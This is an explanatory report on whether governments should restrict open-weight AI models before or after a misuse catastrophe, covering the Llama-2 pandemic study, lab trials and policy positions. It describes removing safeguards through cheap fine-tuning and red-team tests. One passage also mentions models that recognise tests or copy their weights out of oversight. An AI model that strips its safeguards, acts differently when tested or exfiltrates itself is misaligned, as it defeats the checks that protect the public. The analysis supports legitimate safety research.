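# AI safety groups on restricting open-weight models before or after a misuse catastrophe

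## Why does it matter whether restrictions come before or after release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, stay private, and users reach the model only through a service the developer controls.

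People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about how hard to press governments to limit open release. The main concern in this debate is a misuse catastrophe, meaning mass death or very large economic damage that people cause deliberately with AI's help, chiefly through biological or cyber attacks. Some safety organisations want governments to keep dangerous models from open release before anyone comes to harm. Others with the same long-term worries would not campaign for this, and some expect a first, smaller disaster to lead to restrictions anyway. How risky it is to wait depends largely on what anyone can still do once the weights are out.

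Many people call open-weight models "open-source", but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. The difference matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

### What a developer can do after finding misuse

If a developer learns that people are using its closed model to plan attacks, it can monitor for misuse, cut off particular users, improve its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) and, if all that fails, withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out these options in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

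Developers of closed models do use these powers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order cut off access within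 days, which no order could have done for a model already on thousands of private computers.

The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it and publish a safer version. It can also invoke its licence, though licences have done little so far. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although Meta's terms forbade it. Supporters of open release mostly accept these limits. A letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), grants that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it disagrees about the remedy.

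### The irreversibility argument

The case for acting early starts with how copies spread. A published model is a set of files that people download, repost and build variants of, often in several countries within days, and nobody keeps a list of who holds a copy.

Users can also remove the safeguards from their copies. If a filter runs alongside the model, they can leave it out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but users can do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A 2023 study did this to Meta's Llama 2. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, that users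 had explicitly modified to lack safeguards.

Some recent models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive-hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). In AISI's own hacking tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a task but complied when asked again.

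A law passed after a disaster can ban future releases and make it a crime to possess the old model, but officials cannot find all the existing copies. If the model that helped cause the disaster had open weights, other people can keep using it while legislators debate. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Anthropic have both said publicly that such a release cannot be undone.

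A government that restricts a model too early can lift the restriction the next year, but one that waits until after release cannot reverse its mistake. Early restriction also does some harm that cannot be undone. Researchers, for instance, lose a year of work on the model's internals. Microsoft also argues in its letter that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, and that defenders need models of comparable strength. Irreversibility therefore does not by itself settle how dangerous a model must be before a government should block it, but it does mean that the government has to decide before release, on whatever evidence exists by then.

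### Capabilities that appear after release

That evidence is also limited because a test before release measures only what people can get out of a model with the methods available at the time, and those methods improve while the weights stay in circulation.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the usual example. When Meta published its weights in July 2024, the model was an ordinary language model that answered more or less directly. In February 2025 researchers released s1, a dataset of only about a thousand worked examples of long, step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning on so few examples costs very little, and it is enough to turn a model like Llama 3.1 405B into a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering and so does better on hard questions. Nobody testing the model in July 2024 could have measured that ability, because the method for bringing it out did not yet exist.

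In practice the discovery changed little, because DeepSeek had already published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and R1 was much cheaper to run. But if governments had halted open releases at the end of 2024, the discovery would have made Llama 3.1 405B the strongest open reasoning model in the world, months after the ban. A late restriction therefore stops people from getting new open models, but the models they already have can still become more capable.

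It is unclear how much fine-tuning can add to a model's abilities after release. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples presumably draws on knowledge the model already has, so there should be some limit. Casper and colleagues describe such "capability overhangs" as poorly understood for open-weight models. One response is to judge a model by the computing power used to train it, which does not change later, instead of by its measured abilities, but this would also flag many harmless models.

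Developers' tests often leave out even attack methods that already exist. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for attacking models' safeguards, criticizes evaluators for frequently testing only the original, unmodified model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

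### What a late restriction can still reach

Nobody can recall model weights once they are released, but some action is still possible. Khawam concludes that export controls can work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. There are several candidate chokepoints.

Hosting sites are the most obvious target for restrictions after release. A government can order Hugging Face to take a model down, which makes the model harder to find. This would not stop a capable group, which will have a copy or know someone who does. It might stop some people with little skill and patience, and much of the worry about misuse concerns people who could not do the harm unaided. However, Casper and colleagues note that such platforms already struggle to identify and remove models that break their own content rules, and renamed or modified copies would make this harder.

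A law could also require cloud companies to refuse certain models or check their customers. This would affect many users of the largest open-weight models, who rent server hardware because few individuals own it. Governments can similarly limit who runs big models at scale by controlling who buys advanced processors. But some dangerous uses need very little computing, such as getting instructions and some help with errors in the laboratory. In one of AISI's tests, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hardware requirements also fall over time. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the frontier, the most capable models at a given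 time, within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

A law passed after a model's release can still restrict new releases, and that is where it would mainly have an effect. If models keep getting stronger, the unreleased ones matter most, so stopping them is worth a good deal even after an earlier model has been released. That would take more than one government, though, because the strongest open-weight models now come from China. The American and Chinese governments have both at least considered restrictions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) reported that the United States seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and that China was weighing export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. The American motive was largely commercial. There are also measures short of a ban. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy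 Press calls banning open models a "terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

If developers could build safeguards that fine-tuning does not remove, much of the irreversibility argument would no longer apply, because a permanent copy of a model that cannot help with a bioweapon is of little concern. Researchers have tried two main approaches to building such safeguards, with quite different results.

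One approach is to train a finished model to resist tampering, but progress has been poor. Researchers usually measure a defence by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning it withstands, each step being one small adjustment of the weights. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples. But when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and the ones that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Researchers continue to propose new defences, as in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), and to study their failures. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defences erode as training continues.

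The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University removed text on dual-use biology. The resulting models scored low on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge and did as well as unfiltered models on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of words). Casper puts the improvement over earlier methods at roughly tenfold.

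This is the most encouraging result in the field, but it has limits. Ten thousand steps may not be much of a barrier, since Casper and colleagues point out that attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, but nobody has established how large an obstacle it is. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. When researchers gave one a relevant paper or textbook passage, it answered the questions well, which is a problem now that models routinely search the web. Filtering also seems to suit whole fields of science better than hacking, where the skills of attack and defence are hard to separate.

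It is also unknown how well filtering works in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as models got larger, which is encouraging, but those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters. The paper also notes that developers of biological AI models, which work with genomes and proteins instead of text, already rely on filtering as their main safeguard, and that nobody had yet tested how well it resists tampering in those models.

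For now, a developer who wants to be able to change course later has to keep the weights private. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, for example to a small group of testers first, so that problems surface while the developer can still respond.

### How much notice the lag gives

Open-weight models trail closed ones, and the delay serves as a warning period. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by taking the best open-weight model's score on a common index and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

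In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated for Epoch AI that it was six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. Earlier in the year, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Estimates also depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate how well open models perform. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use. Laboratories may have had the same abilities in private for longer, though that extra time helps outsiders only if the laboratories tell them about those abilities.

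AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". When a closed model shows a new ability to find software flaws, defenders with access to it can look for and fix those flaws before an open-weight model gives everyone the same ability.

Events in autumn 2026 tested this idea. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking ability. Lambert judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold when it came out in August. He first wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been open from the start. After a wave of critical software flaws became public in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles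 software. Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Cybersecurity is probably a favourable case for advance notice, since a company can write and ship a patch in days or weeks. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer, so three or seven months' notice would help much less against a new pathogen. AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other abilities.

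A government can use the lag to decide whether the next open release should go ahead, but only until the developer publishes the weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro's level of ability, the public warning lasted 64 days, from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to 4 November 2026, when Kimi's weights came out. Defenders who had not finished by then have to keep working while copies are already in circulation.

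## What did the 2023 Llama-2 study show about pandemic risk?

Advance notice helps least against a new pathogen, so people who want restrictions on open-weight models often base their case on biological risks. Many cite an early experiment from October 2023, in which Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, several from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether Meta's Llama-2-70B would help someone obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The model is long obsolete, but the researchers' main argument was about later models.

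### The experiment

The researchers ran a hackathon with seventeen participants, whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level. The participants posed as bioterrorists and made their intentions as plain as they could. They had one to three hours with the standard model and a "Spicy" version with its safeguards removed, which the researchers had also trained on published virology papers. They could search the web for papers the models suggested. The researchers scored the chat logs against a private list of the information a person would need.

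The standard model usually refused to help, while the Spicy version gave some participants nearly all the key information. Eleven of the seventeen participants followed the instructions closely. Nobody obtained a sufficient plan, though one participant came very close. All but one participant found the Spicy version much more helpful than the standard one.

That last result shows only how well refusals work against someone who makes no effort to hide their intent, presumably the easiest kind of attacker to stop. The participants announced a purpose that Meta had trained the standard model to refuse. A real attacker would probably disguise the questions as ordinary research, and might get more out of the standard model than these participants did.

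Removing the safeguards cost about $200, and the extra virology training cost about $20. The researchers estimated that training Llama-2-70B from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million in rented computing. Because Meta had already paid for that training, anyone could get a version without safeguards for less than a hundredth of one percent of the original cost.

### The inference to future models

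Gopal and colleagues reasoned that if anyone can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards, the help people get from it depends on what information it contains and how well it can explain it. Because developers were making models more capable every year, the researchers thought an open release would eventually give everyone the equivalent of an expert virologist who answers every question, however good the developer's safeguards were. They did not claim that Llama 2 itself could bring about a pandemic.

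The part about safeguards has held up fairly well, since fine-tuning still defeats every defence that developers have added to a finished model. But "however good" was a stronger claim than an experiment on one model could support. Later work suggests that developers can at least make an attacker's job harder by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

The argument also needs two assumptions that the experiment did not test. The first is that a lack of expert guidance is what stops people from making such weapons. The second is that a model's guidance would be much better than what they could find without it.

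### Liability and compulsory insurance

The researchers wrote that preventing mass harm would require keeping the weights of highly capable models from spreading. The law they proposed was milder. It would let a developer publish a model but hold it liable if the weights contributed to a foreseeable catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of economic damage, no matter who carried out the attack. Legislators might set the threshold at some fraction of the toll of Covid-19. The same liability would apply if the developer leaked the weights by accident, or if an employee or an outside hacker stole them.

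The precedent is nuclear power, where a plant's owner is liable for the damage it causes, regardless of fault. The researchers called their version a less severe application of the same principle and allowed for a cap on liability. They thought the European Union's draft AI Act would not hold the developer liable in a case like this. Liability would probably fall on whoever had removed the safeguards and reposted the model, and that person might never be identified.

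Developers would also have to buy insurance or face severe criminal penalties. An insurer would charge little for a model with no biological ability and more for a capable one, and it would want outside experts to test the model first. Liability normally applies after harm occurs, but developers would have to pay the premium before release, so the proposal is an early restriction.

One critic predicted that if governments had required catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, almost nobody would have released any. On this view, the proposed insurance requirement would amount to a ban. Whether it would depends on the premiums, which are hard to predict because insurers have almost no past attacks to calculate from. If they charged heavily for their own uncertainty, even a fairly harmless model could become too expensive to publish. The law would also do little about developers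 in other countries.

### The missing control group

The best-known criticism of the study came within days from a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*. The blogger argues that any evidence for restricting open-weight models should show both that the models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a large part of what stops people from causing harm. Governments do not censor physics textbooks to prevent atomic bombs, for example, because the hard part is getting refined uranium.

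The Llama-2 study had no group that used only a search engine, so it could not meet the first requirement. The team compiled its own list from public sources, which shows that experts could find the information without a model, but nobody knew how much a non-expert would find in three hours of searching. The researchers defended their conclusion by saying that language models make information easier to find and understand. 1a3orn rewrote that passage with "Google search" in place of the models, and it became an equally good argument for outlawing search engines.

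1a3orn also objected to a change the researchers made in the paper's second version, dated 1 November 2023. Early critics had pointed out that any dangerous information might have come from the virology papers used in the extra training. In the second version, the researchers stated that this training had not changed the model's overall performance, but they reported no experiment comparing the model with and without it.

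One of the study's co-authors responded publicly. The team had considered a search-only group but decided against it, and the co-author agreed that without one, the study did not show that the open-weight models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The co-author remained concerned about future models, arguing that people find language models useful because they work like cheap, always-available experts, even when the underlying facts are public. The co-author asked whether the sceptics would bet that language models would have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years, and if not, why weapons should be different.

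That is a good question for anyone who thinks models will never affect pandemic risk, but it doesn't show how large the effect will be, or whether people working on vaccines and detection will gain as much. Some critics also doubted that a lack of advice was the main obstacle, since following a laboratory protocol takes practice and equipment. The co-author replied that beginners in a laboratory mostly need answers to questions they would otherwise ask a senior colleague.

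Kaufman (2023), who worked at SecureBio but was writing in a personal capacity, found it unclear in *Public Weights?* which of two messages the paper was meant to convey. The first was that publishing a model's weights lets other people remove its safeguards, which he thought the study demonstrated well. The second was that current models without safeguards already help people cause a pandemic. For that claim, he wanted to see a control group without a language model. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%.

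In the paper's second version, the researchers shifted towards the claim about later models. They added "future" to the title, which now asked whether publishing the weights of "future large language models" would give many people access to pandemic agents.

Some of the disagreement was hard to settle in public. A SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers hold back some of their evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. This is probably true, but it means outsiders can't check whether the researchers have interpreted that evidence correctly.

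### What better tests show about closed models

In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial with the internet-only control group that the Llama-2 study lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

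Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is some evidence against a very large effect, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about a quarter of the completion rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

There were signs of a modest benefit. The people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

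Models do far better on written tests. In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory problems that people normally learn to solve through experience. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). Scores have kept rising since, and in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's 2026 model beat every earlier one on three of four knowledge tests.

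A high score shows the model has the knowledge, but a novice still has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the work by hand. Even so, developers have relied heavily on such tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

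Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do. Transformer reports that in exercises run by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts.

Developers have meanwhile taken precautions without waiting for proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. It has set a higher threshold for models that could replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach that threshold, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination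 in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

SecureBio reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, and assessed the current risk that it would substantially enable a catastrophe. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons, and low, "but with substantial uncertainty", for novel ones (Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, August 2026). These ratings are much lower than the Llama-2 study might lead one to expect for a model so much more capable than Llama 2.

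A low probability can still mean many expected deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the danger from lone attackers by multiplying the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would become an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

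The 90% range around the 1.0% figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and the result depends on guesses about how many people would ever try. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and reached broadly similar central estimates. The Active Site trial did not find that AI increased the share of people finishing the core tasks. But the top of its confidence interval would mean about 17% of people finishing with AI, against 6.6% without, so the trial does not quite rule out an increase of ten percentage points.

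### What this means for open-weight models

There is much less direct evidence about open-weight models. The Active Site trial did not include any, and SecureBio's review concerned a closed model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, as capable as possible in biology. They ran four SecureBio tests on it before and after, and compared it with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Comparing a model with others in this way estimates what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. That is a sensible way to judge one release, but many releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot. The tests also measured the model's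 abilities, and nobody knows how much those abilities would help a person in a laboratory. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, but that doesn't show how much the model would help either, because a model can comply with a request without giving useful answers.

People therefore mostly have to infer the risk of open-weight models from evidence about closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index, so it is very probably more capable than Claude Opus 4 and the models in the Active Site trial. If Anthropic was right to take precautions in May 2025, anyone can now download a model that raises the same doubt. Casper and colleagues draw a similar inference from closed developers' reports that their models are approaching critical risk thresholds. The inference is uncertain because a general score is an imperfect guide to ability in biology,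 and some developers may have filtered their training data. Ryan Greenblatt goes further and estimates deaths from open release in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*.

SecureBio's ratings apply less well to open-weight models than the test scores do. Its rating of the current risk from Claude Opus 4.6 presumably reflects Anthropic's safeguards and monitoring. An open-weight model with the same abilities would lack that protection, so the risk should be higher, though nobody has measured by how much.

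In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. These cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, since much legitimate research could also help someone build one. Anthropic could notice and intervene only because the scientists were using its own service.

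## What have safety groups asked governments to do before a catastrophe?

Safety groups that worry about open-weight models have mostly asked governments for measures narrower than a ban on all open releases. A government could instead forbid only releases above some level of capability, require developers to test their models first, or make developers pay for harm, as Gopal and her colleagues proposed with their compulsory insurance. The Center for AI Policy, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and Anthropic have supported thresholds, tests or liability, but none has publicly asked for a ban on open-weight models as a category. A low enough threshold or a hard enough test would still keep nearly every strong model from open release.

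### The 2024 consultation

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was responsible for the report. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332.

The Center for AI Policy made two main recommendations in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024). The government should get better at monitoring AI and forecasting when highly capable systems might arrive, and it should prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second depends on the first, because an agency that discovers the risk after release can no longer keep the weights private. The group, which lobbied for laws against catastrophic AI risk, wound down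 in 2025, according to its newsletter *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

MIRI (2024) told the NTIA that AI systems at the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. It wanted to set a precedent for later systems, under which a developer could publish weights only if it was confident that doing so would not cause significant harm.

Besides irreversibility, MIRI's main reason was that nobody can reliably tell what a model can do. Developers cannot predict a model's abilities before training it, and later tests can miss some. To test for misuse risk, MIRI suggested that evaluators, including outsiders, use every feasible enhancement to try to get the model's help with a task such as developing a biological weapon. If they fail despite a thorough attempt, the model may be safe to publish.

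MIRI was less confident about tests for loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against human interests in ways people cannot stop. A capable model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. It might also copy its weights to unmonitored computers. MIRI thought major developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but that smaller or less careful groups running a published model probably would not.

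A very capable model probably could not meet MIRI's standard. MIRI wrote that nobody could yet be confident that a model lacked particular dangerous abilities, and that fine-tuning would probably undo any such guarantee. If applied strictly, the standard would therefore be much like a ban on publishing strong models. MIRI accepted that this would hinder outside researchers, who use open weights to study how models work and make them safer. It considered such research a good reason for openness with the models of 2024, and suggested that the government fund limited access for researchers to the internals of later ones.

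MIRI also warned against relying on a fixed limit on computing power. Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. MIRI cited an estimate that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months, so after two years developers would need only an eighth as much. MIRI wanted a regulator that could lower the threshold quickly and base it on forecasts. Such forecasts are hard to get right. MIRI roughly estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about two years, but more recent estimates put the lag at months.

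### The NTIA's decision to monitor

NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report considered whether the government should restrict open weights, promote them, or monitor the risks while preparing to act, and it recommended monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also recommended that the government fund research, develop risk thresholds and measure how long open models take to match closed ones. The government could still restrict open weights if the risks grew.

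The NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. The lag between closed and open models helps only if a closed model shows the dangerous ability first and officials have already agreed on a threshold and have the legal power to enforce it.

Governments have since done some of this monitoring. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models in preliminary hacking tests. It was useful to have this result before the weights came out, but Moonshot alone decided whether to publish them.

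### Broader proposals from MIRI and CAIS

MIRI has since made a much larger request. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop countries from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale, whether or not its developer meant to publish it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models.

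The treaty would prevent new open-weight frontier models as a side effect, but it would do little about those already released. Removing the safeguards from one of them, as Gopal and colleagues did with Llama 2, takes far too little computing to reach even the monitoring threshold. This gap matters less to MIRI than it would to a biosecurity group, because Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty mainly to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they think humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented misuse catastrophe. They accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

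In August 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, wrote in *AISN #78* that attackers generally have an advantage over defenders, but it did not call for a ban. If someone released a deadly pathogen, CAIS said, AI could help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, also wrote the paper on managing open-weight risk with Casper and 20 others. The group, which includes a Hugging Face employee, describes 16 unsolved technical problems, such as how to filter training data and track modified copies, and explicitly leaves out governance. His co-authorship shows that he takes the risks seriously, but not which laws he wants.

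The best guide to what safety groups have requested is a national security strategy that Hendrycks wrote in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) summarised it in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* as calling on governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and have developers protect model weights like classified intelligence. The full strategy proposed that countries agree not to publish the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist. It also favoured mandatory government testing of safeguards, and a legal presumption that a developer is partly liable if someone uses its model to cause mass harm. CAIS's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged policymakers to put the strategy into action.

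CAIS's leadership has therefore supported a ban on open-weight models above a threshold, but not on all open-weight models. How much this would forbid depends on how governments measure the threshold. In 2025, o3 beat most expert virologists on SecureBio's written test. If governments used a test like that, the best open-weight models of 2026 might well exceed the threshold, whether or not they would help a novice much in a laboratory.

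Özcan and colleagues, a group of European researchers, propose common rules for releasing models in tiers, under which developers would open a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that each developer now makes this decision alone, with no shared standards.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

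Kimi K3 made the question a public dispute. It came close to the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight developers, including through sanctions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed after initially holding back, but Anthropic did not sign.

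The companies argued that open weights let small businesses and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they said that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that when many users rely on a few such models, one failure can affect them all. They also said that open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards. EleutherAI, which helped produce the most promising research on filtering dangerous knowledge out of models, was one of the signatories.

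They also asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Under that standard, governments could act before a model's release if laboratory tests are enough to demonstrate a harm. But if the standard requires actual victims, governments could have to wait for a catastrophe before acting on biological weapons.

Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security because legitimate American businesses are not the likely attackers.

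Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether a model behaves as intended, and would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. They would have to apply worldwide to be effective, and Amodei thought China might agree because biological attacks threaten it too. His other two requests were to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop companies from copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale by training on the models' outputs.

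Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, he feared it would favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He accepted that this was uncertain and wanted testing to settle it. Testing can settle only part of it, because it can show what help a model gives an attacker but not how fast a country would make and distribute a vaccine.

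Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stands to gain if governments restrict free competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that "that has never been my goal". Outsiders can't check his motives, but they can see that he rejected the measure that would most obviously have helped his company. Mandatory testing could still favour Anthropic, because the developer of a closed model that fails can add monitoring and try again, while the developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent fix. The companies on the other side also have interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and several signatories use Chinese models in their own products.

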